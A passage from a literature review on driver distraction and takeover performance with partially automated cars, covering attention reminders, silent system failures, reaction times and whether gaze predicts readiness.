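| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B did these tasks less with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and more later. The last column is a reason for caution, because group B's 24.7% comes from little more than half an hour of driving. Nearly all of that 24.7% was eating, drinking, grooming and similar tasks, which can occupy the hands while the eyes stay mostly on the road. In group A, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the last two weeks was not statistically significant.

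Group C behaved differently from the start, with twice as much activity under Pilot Assist as in manual driving. These drivers spent far more time on motorways and used the system much more. They also had newer software, which kept the steering active in more places, and their training had stressed the system's benefits. Reagan and colleagues can't tell which of these differences mattered.

*Understanding the Impact of Technology*, from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI), summarises two naturalistic studies. Drivers with previous experience of partial automation were almost twice as likely to be distracted with it on as when driving manually. Less experienced drivers were less likely to be distracted with it on, though they tended to be somewhat drowsy.

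### What drivers learn from attention reminders

Most partially automated cars remind drivers to pay attention, and drivers learn how the reminders work. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and had never used partial automation before. The drivers covered about 19,600 kilometres with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders.

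At that time, Autopilot monitored attention mainly by detecting whether the driver turned the wheel slightly or used its scroll buttons, not by tracking where the driver was looking. The first reminder was a silent message and a flashing blue light on the centre screen. If the driver did not respond, the car added sounds and eventually slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. In 98% of cases, the warnings ended with the silent reminder.

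First-stage reminders became more frequent, from about one every 6 kilometres in the first week to one every 5 in the fourth. Reminders that escalated became rarer, from about one every 380 kilometres to one every 1,070. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do other things before the warnings became unpleasant.

Drivers also changed what they did in the seconds around a first-stage reminder. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time with no hand on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and time on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. Time spent looking down or over the shoulder also rose by 9 points, but time looking at the centre screen fell by 8, so time looking at the road can hardly have changed. This is still a change for the worse, because the centre screen shows the car's speed and the state of Autopilot, which drivers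 can't see while looking at a phone in their lap.

The drivers did not get faster at putting a hand back on the wheel. If both hands were off when the reminder began, they took about 2.8 seconds in both the first and fourth weeks. But they did start taking their hands off again about 1.1 seconds sooner after the reminder ended.

Drivers looked at the road or mirrors 56% of the time while a first-stage reminder was showing, compared with 77% just before. The message was on the centre screen, so they had to look there to read it. In about half of the cases with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder started.

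Lockouts, the strongest measure, happened 16 times, mostly in the first two weeks. One driver accounted for 12 of them, so the decline is weak evidence about drivers in general. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip.

The extra first-stage reminders don't show that the system made drivers less attentive. Every car had the same reminders, and without them the drivers might have looked away even more. To measure the effect of reminders, researchers would have to give some drivers a different version, or none, which would be hard to justify on public roads. Mueller and colleagues also coded behaviour only around reminders, so their figures don't cover whole trips.

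### Less to do, more trust or easier roads?

Drivers might look away more because partial automation does much of their work, because they have come to trust it, or because they use it where driving is already easy. They might also switch it on in order to do something else. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), another study of Tesla drivers, found that 16 owners began looking down and at the centre stack more as soon as they switched on Autopilot. That is too soon for boredom to set in, but it is what we would expect if they had already decided to do something else, such as answer a message.

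Easier roads can't be the whole explanation. *The Effect of Driving Automation on Drivers' Anticipatory Glances* (He, Kanaan and Donmez, 2021) compared two simulator experiments with 32 people each. People drove manually in one experiment and with partial automation in the other, on the same rural roads and highways and in the same traffic. Half of each group could search for items on a screen whenever they liked.

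When the screen task was available, drivers with automation spent less of their time watching the road than manual drivers did, by 11 percentage points. Without the task, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they watched the road, and drivers with automation spent 10 percentage points more of their time looking at clues to what other traffic was about to do, such as a car signalling to overtake.

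So having less to do gives drivers spare attention, which they turn to the traffic or to a screen, depending on what is there. It does not in itself draw their eyes off the road. The comparison between manual and automated driving is limited because the researchers ran the two experiments separately and did not randomly assign people to them.

Groups A and B in the Volvo trial provide the best evidence that trust plays a part. Pilot Assist took over the same driving work in the first week as in the fourth, yet these drivers didn't do more secondary tasks until later. Something besides workload must have changed, and growing trust is the obvious candidate. But the drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, and they may have learned how long they could ignore its reminders, as the Tesla drivers apparently did.

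Different designs can separate these explanations:

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Make automation available on randomly chosen days, on the same commute | Whether it increases looking away when the roads are the same and drivers can't choose the day | Whether the cause is less work or more trust |
| Follow new users for months, with regular manual driving for comparison | Whether behaviour changes while the workload stays the same | Whether drivers are learning to trust the system or just getting used to the car and its reminders |
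| Give randomly chosen drivers the same system but different experience of its errors | Whether trust affects where they look | How large the effect is in everyday driving |

None of the field studies here randomly assigned the use of automation. Anderson and colleagues came closest to ruling out easier roads as an explanation for differences in glances, by matching automated and manual segments from the same drivers on features such as the time of day. But the drivers still chose when to switch the system on, and their reasons for doing so may also have affected how long they looked away.

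### How much of this applies at 30 to 50 km/h?

The Volvo trial, the reminder study and the Swedish sequences provide little evidence about city driving. Anderson's segments are the most relevant, but their average speed was about 69 km/h, which is more typical of a suburban main road than of a street with a 30 km/h limit.

Within those segments, drivers' longest looks away were about a third of a second longer below 60 km/h than above it. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that the effect of automation differed between the two speed ranges, although with only 12 drivers they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

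The type of road may matter more than the speed. Under the lenient definition, automation added 0.95 seconds of looking away per ten-second segment on roads that vehicles can enter only by ramps. It added only 0.30 seconds on streets, and the increase on streets was not statistically significant.

Junctions are a particular concern in towns. Drivers with automation looked away for 3.7 seconds longer than manual drivers (strict definition) in segments that ended with the car going straight through a junction, but only 0.3 seconds longer in segments that ended with a turn. Checking for side traffic does not explain this, because when going straight they also looked away about 2.5 more times under the lenient definition, which counts the side windows as road.

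Anderson and colleagues suggest that manual drivers look away less as they cross a junction, while drivers with automation do so only when they turn. But they classified each 30-second segment by its last six seconds and measured looking away over the whole segment, so much of the extra looking away may have happened well before the junction, when it was less dangerous.

Drivers on city streets therefore probably look away more with partial automation than without it, but the motorway percentages may not apply there. A driver who looks down for two seconds at 40 km/h travels 22 metres, and that stretch of a city street can easily include a pedestrian crossing.

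## What happens when the car gives no warning?

When the car gives no warning, drivers have to notice the problem themselves, and a driver looking at a phone may take several seconds to do so. In one simulator experiment on silent failures, drivers took about 0.7 seconds longer to respond when they were doing a task on a screen, and their cars left the lane more than twice as often. Watching the road is not always enough. In another simulator, a car ran wide in a bend, and none of the drivers using its automation kept it in the lane. Recordings from real roads show that the danger often keeps growing for a second or so after the driver steps in, but they don't show where the driver was looking beforehand.

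### What a test with a beep leaves out

A sound reaches drivers wherever they are looking. That is why people typing on a phone in the Austrian test reacted in about 1.4 to 1.6 seconds on average, although they spent most of the time looking down. Without the sound, the response has more parts:

time to respond = time until the driver looks up + time to recognise the problem + time to act

A warning beep makes the driver look up from the phone and makes it obvious that something is wrong, so tests with a beep mostly measure how long the driver takes to act. When the car fails silently, the time until the driver looks up ranges from zero to the full length of a glance, depending on where the driver is looking when the fault begins.

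Silent failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. According to *PADA-AD Test*, which describes a standardised takeover test, a Level 2 system may keep driving towards something it has not detected, or it may suddenly stop working without warning. If the automated steering stops working, the car starts to drift, and the driver may feel this even while looking at a phone. If the system has not detected a pedestrian, the car moves as smoothly as before, and the driver has to see the pedestrian to know that anything is wrong.

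Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Awareness to Intent* that silent failures are probably more common than takeover requests at Level 2, although most research has studied takeover requests.

### Steering that drops out or drifts

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, tested 30 drivers in a moving simulator on a motorway at 113 km/h. Each driver completed two automated drives of about 12 minutes. In both, they read aloud words on roadside signs, which kept them looking at the road. In one, they also searched grids of 16 arrows on a touchscreen for an arrow pointing up, and tried to beat a target score.

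Six times per drive, the automation switched off silently and the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, making the car begin to drift very slightly. A dashboard display changed to show that the automation was off, but drivers had to look at it to find out.

| | Signs only | Signs and arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to take over | 1.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Share of fixations on the road ahead, 10 s before the failure | 75% | 34% |
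| Share of fixations on the road ahead, 2 s after the failure | 64% | 54% |
| Mean fixation on the road, 2 s after the failure | 1.69 s | 1.01 s |
| Lane excursions | 15 | 35 |

The paper swaps the two drives' takeover times in the sentence that reports them. As written, the times contradict the statement in the same sentence that the arrows slowed drivers down. The table gives the times in the order that fits the rest of the results.

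Every driver eventually noticed every failure, but the averages don't show how widely drivers differed. The published standard errors imply that the spread in individual drivers' average times was nearly three times as large with the arrows as without them. The centre of the car crossed into the next lane, which counted as a lane excursion, after roughly one failure in five with the arrows and one in twelve without them.

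Drivers also looked at the dashboard more after a failure, apparently to check whether the automation was still on. In the drive without arrows, the share of fixations on the area containing the display, the steering wheel and the driver's lap rose from 19% to 33%, while the share on the road fell. With the arrows, drivers hardly looked at the side mirrors, even though many were drifting towards another lane.

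Drivers took over sooner in bends than on straight sections (1.52 seconds compared with 2.41), probably because the car visibly stopped following the road. Yet 32 of the 50 lane excursions began in bends, where even a fast reaction was often too late because the car needs more correction and leaves the lane sooner.

These times are probably shorter than they would be on a real road. Louw and colleagues had told the drivers that the automation would fail, and it did every few minutes. Drivers took 2.21 seconds on average for the first failure of each kind and 1.57 seconds for the third. A driver whose car has steered itself without trouble for months has had no such practice, though real danger might make people more alert than a simulator does.

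Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, varied how quickly the car drifted. Twenty people supervised a simulated car at about 29 km/h in tight bends, with their hands resting loosely on the wheel and nothing else to look at. If T is the time the car would take to leave the road without any intervention, the average results fit a simple line:

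time left at takeover ≈ 0.33 + 0.36 × T

reaction time ≈ T − time left = 0.64 × T − 0.33

Reaction time is about 1.1 seconds when the car would leave the road in 2.2 seconds, and about 4.2 seconds when it would leave in 7.1 seconds. Drivers took longer to respond to gentle drifts, but still had more time left when they did. Researchers therefore can't use a single reaction time for all silent failures.

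Listening for target letters reduced the time left by about 0.1 seconds and made drivers' first steering correction about 12% smaller. Drivers almost always stayed on the road, but they had practised on nearly 200 short runs. Mole and colleagues used their model to predict what would happen if the car went straight on in a typical British rural or motorway bend and drivers took one second longer to respond. The car would leave its lane in more than 75% of these failures. They chose one second to represent surprise, but looking at a phone could easily delay drivers by as much.

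### Hazards that the car does not react to

A car that fails to brake gives the driver less to notice than one that drifts. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, cite an experiment by Young and colleagues in which the automation did not respond to a braking vehicle ahead. Drivers braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than in manual driving.

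Zangi and colleagues (2022) tested whether a visual-manual task makes hazards harder to spot. They randomly divided 37 people into two groups, and each person drove twice in a simulator. One group, which had no secondary task, drove once manually and once with partial automation. The other group used partial automation on both drives but did the task on only one, so the researchers could compare the same people with and without it. They recorded eye movements and heart rate throughout.

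Connected Automated Driving's *MEDIATOR project* (2022) reports that drivers were less aware of hazards and had a higher mental workload while doing a secondary task, but it does not give the size of these effects. How drivers divided their glances between the task and the road also affected their chance of identifying a hazard.

Some hazards give an early clue. In a simulator experiment with 48 drivers, Wang and colleagues had a pedestrian step out from behind an advertising board that was visible from about 60 metres away. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in 4.3 seconds. In the Austrian test, drivers typing on a phone looked at it for an average of 3.5 seconds at a time, which would take up most of that period.

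Wang and colleagues also projected information onto the road view, such as boxes around everything the car had detected. During a silent failure, the hazard had no box. The boxes helped drivers understand the situation more than a line showing the car's planned path did, but the line increased their trust more. Neither display can help a driver who is looking down, because both are only visual.

Even after the driver notices the hazard, the car may still be steering towards it. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people supervised a simulated car travelling at 50 km/h as it overtook slower traffic. In each automated run, the car steered into the path of a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. In one version, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel. In the other, the automation gave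 way when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough.

The more drivers and the automation pulled against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them. They had no secondary task and knew that the system might miss things, so the experiment can't show how a distracted driver would cope. But it does show that drivers and the automation can pull against each other, a difficulty that didn't arise in the Austrian test, where touching the wheel was enough to switch openpilot off.

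### A bend the car could not hold

For their own experiment, Paula and colleagues copied a fault they had seen on real roads with Volkswagen and Tesla systems. The simulated car could corner with a sideways acceleration of at most 3 metres per second squared. In a bend with a radius of 190 metres, that allows about 86 km/h:

maximum speed = √(3 × 190) ≈ 23.9 m/s

The car entered the bend too fast, crossed the centre line and headed towards an oncoming vehicle, which it would have hit in about 2.75 seconds. The warning did not appear until 0.35 seconds after the car crossed the line. At 50 km/h, this fault would matter only in bends with a radius below about 64 metres, so it is mainly a problem on faster roads.

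The 32 drivers were aged 24 to 46 and had no secondary task. One was steering manually, and the other 31 had the automation on. After almost nine kilometres without a fault, 29 of those 31 had their hands on or between their knees. All 31 crossed into the oncoming lane and spent an average of 1.9 seconds there.

| Part of the reaction | Mean | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From crossing the line to first moving a hand | 0.37 s | 0.25–0.49 s |
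| From moving a hand to starting to steer | 0.44 s | 0.34–0.54 s |
| From starting to steer to the largest wheel angle | 0.65 s | 0.59–0.71 s |
| Total | 1.46 s | 1.18–1.74 s |

Paula and colleagues got the total range by adding the ends of the three intervals. This range describes uncertainty about the average, and individual drivers varied more widely. The total also includes the time until the driver had turned the wheel as far as they would, so it is not comparable with the time to first touch on the test tracks. Drivers started steering after about 0.8 seconds.

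Accident investigators usually assume a steering reaction time of 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for manual driving. Drivers using partial automation took longer, mostly because they had to bring their hands back to the wheel. Previous experience with driver assistance did not significantly affect any part of the reaction.

The 31 drivers reported that they did not realise they had to act until the car was close to the line or crossing it. Until then, the car had looked as if it was taking a bend. By the time the fault was visible, it was too late to stay in the lane, so it would be unfair to conclude that all the drivers were inattentive.

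The same drivers also experienced false emergency braking. The vehicle ahead moved into a turning lane, but the drivers' car braked hard as if that vehicle were still in the way, while a truck followed behind them. This time the car gave an audible and a visual warning, but the driver had to work out that the braking was a mistake and press the accelerator to override it.

Only seven of the 32 participants overrode the braking before the car stopped. Of the other 25, nine did not move their right foot, seven pressed the brake, and nine put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it. Half of the participants had read instructions on how to override the braking, but this made no significant difference. Doing nothing is understandable, since drivers had only moments to decide whether the car had detected something they had missed.

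### Thousands of takeovers on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and after the automation switched off. About two-thirds come from cars using the manufacturer's own system, and the rest from cars running openpilot.

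Drivers often take over for ordinary reasons, such as turning off the road. Wang and Zhou therefore reviewed the recordings by hand and kept 6,206 in which the driver was only staying in the lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, drivers began to act before the automation switched off.

The median gap between the brake press and the automation disengaging was only 0.08 seconds. In many cars, pressing the brake switches the automation off, so the press naturally comes slightly earlier. The moment of disengagement is therefore a poor starting point for timing drivers, and the order of the two events does not show how many drivers had noticed a silent failure.

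The dataset includes 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing) was lower in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

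This does not mean that taking over made things worse. Suppose the gap is 20 metres and closing at 5 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of 4 seconds. It starts to rise only when the car slows, relative to the one ahead, by more than:

closing speed² / gap = 5² / 20 = 1.25 m/s²

Until the driver brakes that hard, the time to collision keeps falling. Wang and Zhou can't tell what would have happened if the automation had stayed on. But a study that stops timing at disengagement leaves out the part of the takeover when the cars are often closest to colliding.

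They also examined 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 97 of them, a vehicle ahead was visible on the video but was missing from the logged data, appeared there late or did not match what was logged. In some of these cases, the car may have failed to detect the vehicle without warning the driver, although the recordings don't show the cause.

ADAS-TO doesn't record the driver's gaze or secondary tasks, so it can't show whether people using phones took over later than others. It also contains only cases in which the automation switched off, so it leaves out those where the driver never noticed a fault and the car carried on.

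### A fault that begins as the driver looks down

The track results give a rough idea of how much a missing warning could matter at 50 km/h. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues found that drivers typing on a phone looked at it for 3.54 seconds at a time and reacted to a beep in 1.35 seconds. Suppose instead that a fault occurs without warning just after the driver looks down, and the driver keeps looking at the phone for the usual 3.54 seconds. The table uses 1.49 seconds for the response after looking up, the average in Louw's experiment for drivers without the arrow task.

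| Situation | Rest of the look at the phone | Response | Total | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep while typing | cut short by the beep | 1.35 s | 1.35 s | 19 m |
| Silent fault, eyes on the road | none | 1.49 s | 1.49 s | 21 m |
| Silent fault halfway through a look | 1.77 s | 1.49 s | 3.26 s | 45 m |
| Silent fault just after looking down | 3.54 s | 1.49 s | 5.03 s | 70 m |

With the worst timing, the driver responds 3.7 seconds later than with a beep, and the car travels another 51 metres. The example combines results from a real car in Austria and a simulated British motorway, so the totals are illustrations and not predictions.

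In Louw's experiment, the arrow task added only 0.7 seconds on average, far less than the worst case here. The failures came at random points in drivers' glances, and drivers could feel the car drift and had road signs as a reason to look up. A pedestrian the car has not detected gives the driver neither of these cues.

Long looks matter more than their average suggests, because a fault is more likely to begin during a long look than a short one. If every look at the phone lasts 3.5 seconds, a fault that begins during one goes unseen for 1.75 seconds on average. If half of the looks last 1.5 seconds and half last 5.5, the average look is still 3.5 seconds, but the average wait rises to:

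(1.5² + 5.5²) / (2 × (1.5 + 5.5)) ≈ 2.3 s

The example also assumes that the driver recognises the problem on the first look up. While typing at 50 km/h, drivers looked at the road for only 0.95 seconds before looking down again, and some drivers fail to act even when they are looking at the hazard. If the driver recognises the fault only on the second look up, the total becomes 3.54 + 0.95 + 3.54 + 1.49 ≈ 9.5 seconds, and the car travels 132 metres.

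## Do eyes on the road and hands on the wheel show that a driver is ready?

Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel do not reliably show that a driver is ready. In a Swedish test-track experiment, 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle in their lane. Nearly all of the 21 were watching the road, and almost all had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. The way drivers divide their glances before a takeover request does give some idea of how soon they will brake.

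### Acting quickly, understanding the scene and driving safely

Takeover readiness has at least three parts, and a driver can do well on one and badly on another. Researchers rarely measure all of them.

| What the driver has to do | Common measures | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Act quickly | Time to touch the wheel, press a pedal or press a button | Whether the action was the right one |
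| Understand the scene | Looks at the road or the hazard, questions after the drive | Whether the driver sees a need to act |
| Drive safely | Collisions, lane position, hardness of braking | Whether the situation was easy enough to survive by luck |

If researchers time only the first touch of the wheel, a driver who reacts dangerously can seem readier than one who reacts safely. Suppose the lane ahead is blocked while other cars are passing on the left. One driver grabs the wheel after 0.7 seconds and swerves into the passing cars. Another looks around for two seconds and then brakes safely. A third sees the blockage at once but does nothing, expecting the car to stop.

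A safe takeover also does not always show that the driver was ready. On a straight, empty track, a driver who doesn't know what is ahead can still take over safely because there is nothing to hit.

### What gaze before a request can predict

Some of the best evidence for glance measures comes from *What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015), which analysed 89 drivers in a moving simulator under Level 3 automation. The car followed an SUV at 120 km/h while the drivers used a rotary knob to type text and search the internet on the central display.

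After two easy takeovers, the SUV swerved around a broken-down vehicle. The driver's car issued a takeover request and began to brake gently, which left the driver 4.9 to 6.6 seconds before a collision. A line of cars filled the left lane, so braking harder was the only safe response.

The researchers coded where each driver looked during the minute before the request. A clustering algorithm then sorted the drivers into three groups by how often they glanced at the display and the longest time they kept their eyes off the road. The algorithm did not use the takeover results.

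| Group | Drivers | Looks at the road per minute | Longest time off the road | Time to brake | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 20 | 1.1 | 44 s | 2.31 s | 9 (45%) |
| Medium-risk | 36 | 4.7 | 21 s | 1.86 s | 11 (31%) |
| Low-risk | 33 | 11.8 | 9 s | 1.63 s | 5 (15%) |

(The collision count for the medium-risk group is calculated. It is the only number that reproduces the paper's test statistic.)

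High-risk drivers braked significantly later than the other two groups. They also collided significantly more often than low-risk drivers, although the overall difference in collisions across the three groups was not quite significant (p = 0.059).

The groups did not differ significantly in how soon they looked at the road (about 0.7 seconds on average) or touched the wheel (about 1.1 seconds). If timing had stopped at the first touch, the groups would have seemed equally ready. Only two drivers hit the broken-down vehicle. The others who crashed hit cars in the left lane, so most collisions probably happened because drivers chose the wrong manoeuvre.

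The prediction is useful but far from precise. If braking times follow a bell curve within each group, a randomly chosen high-risk driver would brake later than a randomly chosen low-risk driver about four times in five. But a warning system that flagged only the high-risk group would have flagged 9 of the 25 drivers who collided, along with 11 who did not.

Drivers' gaze patterns were also only moderately stable. Between the 19th and 26th minutes of automated driving, 67% of drivers stayed in the same gaze-pattern group, compared with about 37% expected by chance. These patterns seem to depend partly on the driver, but a measurement taken early in a trip would soon be out of date for many drivers.

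Zeeb's risk labels don't carry over to Level 2. Even the low-risk drivers watched the road for only 13% of the minute before the request. Drivers typing in the Austrian track test looked up about 11 to 14 times a minute, so by that measure they would resemble Zeeb's low-risk group, although they were neglecting their duty to supervise the car. Zeeb's experiment also doesn't show that making people look up more often would make them brake sooner, since careful drivers may do both.

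*Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (Wan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a much shorter period, the last five seconds before a takeover. "SA" is situation awareness, a driver's understanding of what is around the car and what will happen next. In a Level 3 simulator at 100 km/h, participants watched videos and answered questions, or read news and sent messages. They had five seconds' warning, and the reaction timer stopped when they pressed a takeover button.

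The researchers measured drivers' pupil size, the length of their fixations and the duration of the eye's jumps between fixations. They combined these into a score, which was significantly associated with reaction time. Their best machine-learning model put 82% of test reactions into the right speed class, and the score contributed more to its predictions than any other factor.

Wan and colleagues based that result on only 27 of the 42 people they recruited and 108 of the 168 takeovers. They say they excluded data for poor quality, not for poor takeover performance. But their exclusion criteria included "abnormal experimental responses", which could have removed some of the very slow reactions that matter most for safety.

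They also tested the model on only a fifth of the remaining data, or about 22 takeovers. The 82% accuracy is therefore based on about 18 correct answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 61% to 93%. Because they split the data at random, takeovers by the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. The model may partly have learned to recognise individual drivers, which would not help with a new driver.

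None of the three eye measures records where the driver was looking, so a long fixation on a film counts the same as one on the road. The type of task also changed all three measures without significantly changing reaction time. The score predicts how soon a driver presses a button, which the driver can do without understanding the traffic.

### Eyes can leave the road again after a request

A driver who looks at the road after a take-over request may not keep looking there. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* also covers the half minute after each request, in real traffic on roads with speed limits of 70 or 80 km/h. The 30 participants worked for Volvo Cars. Someone in the back seat drove the car with a hidden steering wheel and pedals, but the researchers told participants that this person was only supervising the automation.

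When the takeover request came, 37% of drivers were looking at the road, but one second later only 8% were. Most had turned to the display behind the steering wheel, which showed the request and a bar that shrank over the six seconds they had to respond. To take over, they had to hold down two buttons on the wheel for 0.6 seconds while the display showed their progress.

Drivers took about 15 seconds to watch the road as much as they did in manual driving, around 71% of the time. A car at 80 km/h travels about 330 metres in that period. Practice over the four requests made no clear difference.

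The fifteen-second result shows that a driver can be holding the wheel, and be fully in charge of the car, while still reading a display. It doesn't measure how long drivers need to become ready, because someone who has just taken over has good reason to check the speed and the mirrors, and no hazard tested how the drivers would have coped.

The request's design probably caused much of this. A spoken request, or one shown near the driver's line of sight, might have kept more drivers looking at the road. This car needed no supervision, but Tesla's Level 2 attention reminders had the same effect, drawing drivers' eyes to the centre screen.

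### Drivers who watched an obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers for *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). In two of them, 76 people supervised a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h for half an hour. The car ahead then swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or a stationary balloon car. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning, and 21 drivers hit the object.

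The drivers had no secondary task, and the researchers had told them that the car could not handle objects in the lane and that they had to supervise it at all times. They also received a reminder whenever they looked away for too long or too often. These reminders kept their eyes on the road but did not prevent the crashes.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video of these 76 drivers to find when each one reacted. The object first came into view about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, then disappeared behind the car ahead, and reappeared about 60 metres away. All but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Yet of the 21 who crashed, about a third never put a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

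Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 without this rule (26%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 17 percentage points fewer crashes with the rule to 25 points more, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Drivers with the rule did not steer sooner.

Keeping hands on the wheel can still help. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that a driver holding the wheel might resist a sudden wrong turn by reflex, and that requiring hands on the wheel could stop people from typing. They also cite an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road then had to put their hands on the wheel, and dealt better with a car that silently drifted out of its lane. An obstacle is different because the driver first has to decide that the car won't avoid it.

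The 21 drivers who crashed seem to have done so because they relied on the car to act. In interviews and questionnaires after the drive, 95% of them said they had expected it to. All 21 were among the 46 of the 76 drivers who reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle.

High- and low-trust drivers looked surprised at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But the typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, that is about 37 and 21 metres away.

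Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay by how fast an object seems to grow as it approaches. For an object straight ahead, the growth of its visual angle is roughly:

rate of growth ≈ width × speed / distance²

As a car approaches an object at a constant speed, the object appears to grow about three times as fast at 21 metres as at 37 metres. Drivers who expect to brake or steer themselves react when the growth becomes worrying. Those who expect the car to brake accept faster growth, because the object would also appear to grow that fast just before an automatic system intervened. They may be too close to avoid a collision by the time they realise that the car won't brake.

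This is plausible but untested. The link with trust also has a weakness, because the researchers asked about trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a balloon car may explain the collision by saying that they trusted the automation.

Noticing the object sooner did not clearly help drivers avoid it. They showed surprise about two seconds earlier when the object was a car than when it was a bag, but they hit the car about as often (8 of 30) as the bag (13 of 46).

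Glances earlier in the drive did give some warning. A 2019 analysis of the preceding half hour by Tivesten and colleagues found three patterns that went with a higher risk of crashing:

- watching the road relatively little, which applied to 70% of those who crashed;
- responding slowly to reminders to look up;
- keeping the eyes unusually concentrated on the centre of the road.

The last of these is a problem for any system that only adds up time spent looking ahead, because such a system would give a nearly perfect score to a driver who stares at the road for half an hour.

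### Seeing a hazard early and acting late

Drivers using automation can also see a hazard as early as they would when driving manually, but respond later. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people in a simulator in Leeds. Participants drove along an urban road at 30 mph (48 km/h), both manually and with Level 2 automation that let them take their hands off the wheel, once by day and once after dark in each mode. They had no secondary task and knew that the car could not detect hazards.

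Each drive had three hazards that required action: a pedestrian crossing from the left, one crossing from the right, and an oncoming car turning across the road. Three similar events, such as a pedestrian stopping at the edge of the road, required no action.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded when drivers first looked at each hazard. For five of the six events, the timing of that first look did not differ significantly between manual and automated driving. For the sixth, a pedestrian on the left who stopped, drivers looked about half a second earlier with the automation on. For all three real hazards, drivers first braked or steered later with the automation on.

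| Hazard | First action, manual | First action, Level 2 | Delay | Distance travelled during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before it developed | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s | 13 m |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s | 9 m |
| Oncoming car | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s | 14 m |

When driving manually, people often slowed down or moved over in case something happened, but with automation they tended to wait until it did. The same difference appeared with pedestrians who never crossed. In the researchers' model, a typical manual driver has about a 50% chance of reacting to such a pedestrian by day, compared with about 12% for a Level 2 driver.

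Some of this difference may come from the experiment's rules. Participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible, and any braking or steering switched it off, so they had a reason not to brake or steer as a precaution. The researchers also counted any steering movement of more than 2 degrees as a reaction, which could include ordinary steering in manual driving. Still, drivers on real roads may also wait, because they find it a nuisance to switch the system off and on again.

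Darkness mainly affected how soon drivers saw hazards. They looked at the pedestrian who stopped on the left 0.64 seconds later in the dark than in daylight. They also looked 0.45 seconds later at the pedestrian who crossed from the left, but this difference just missed the corrected threshold for significance (p = 0.0255 against 0.025). Lighting made no significant difference for the other two kinds of hazard, perhaps because the pedestrian from the right walked faster and the oncoming car was using its indicator.

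Drivers did not act significantly later in the dark than by day, and there was no clear sign that automation delayed them more in the dark. All the sessions took place during working hours, so the results don't show how tired drivers respond at night.

The experiment had no hands-on version of the automation, so it can't show how much of the delay came from drivers' hands being off the wheel. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel. Together with the Swedish result, this suggests that hand position affects how soon drivers can steer more than whether they realise they need to.

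### Fast hands and poor steering

In a second simulator experiment, *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), Zeeb and colleagues looked at how well people drove after taking over. They analysed 79 drivers under Level 3 automation at 120 km/h. The drivers wrote an email, read a news article or watched a video on a touchscreen in the centre of the car, while a group of 11 had no task. In a bend, the lane markings faded and the car gave the driver four seconds to take over. As soon as the automation switched off, a gust of wind pushed the car sideways for ten seconds.

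The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to get their hands on the wheel. But drivers who had been reading then strayed an average of 28 centimetres from the centre of the lane, and those who had been watching a video 29, compared with 20 for those without a task. Nobody had an accident, and the extra eight or nine centimetres would rarely matter on an open motorway, but they could beside a lorry or in a narrow lane through roadworks.

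These results do not rule out an effect of distraction on takeover time. More than a third of the drivers let the four seconds run out because nothing urgent was happening, which could have hidden a delay. Among those who acted within that time, drivers watching a video took 3.0 seconds to switch the automation off, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with no task. The group without a task had only 11 people, so the experiment could detect only large effects.

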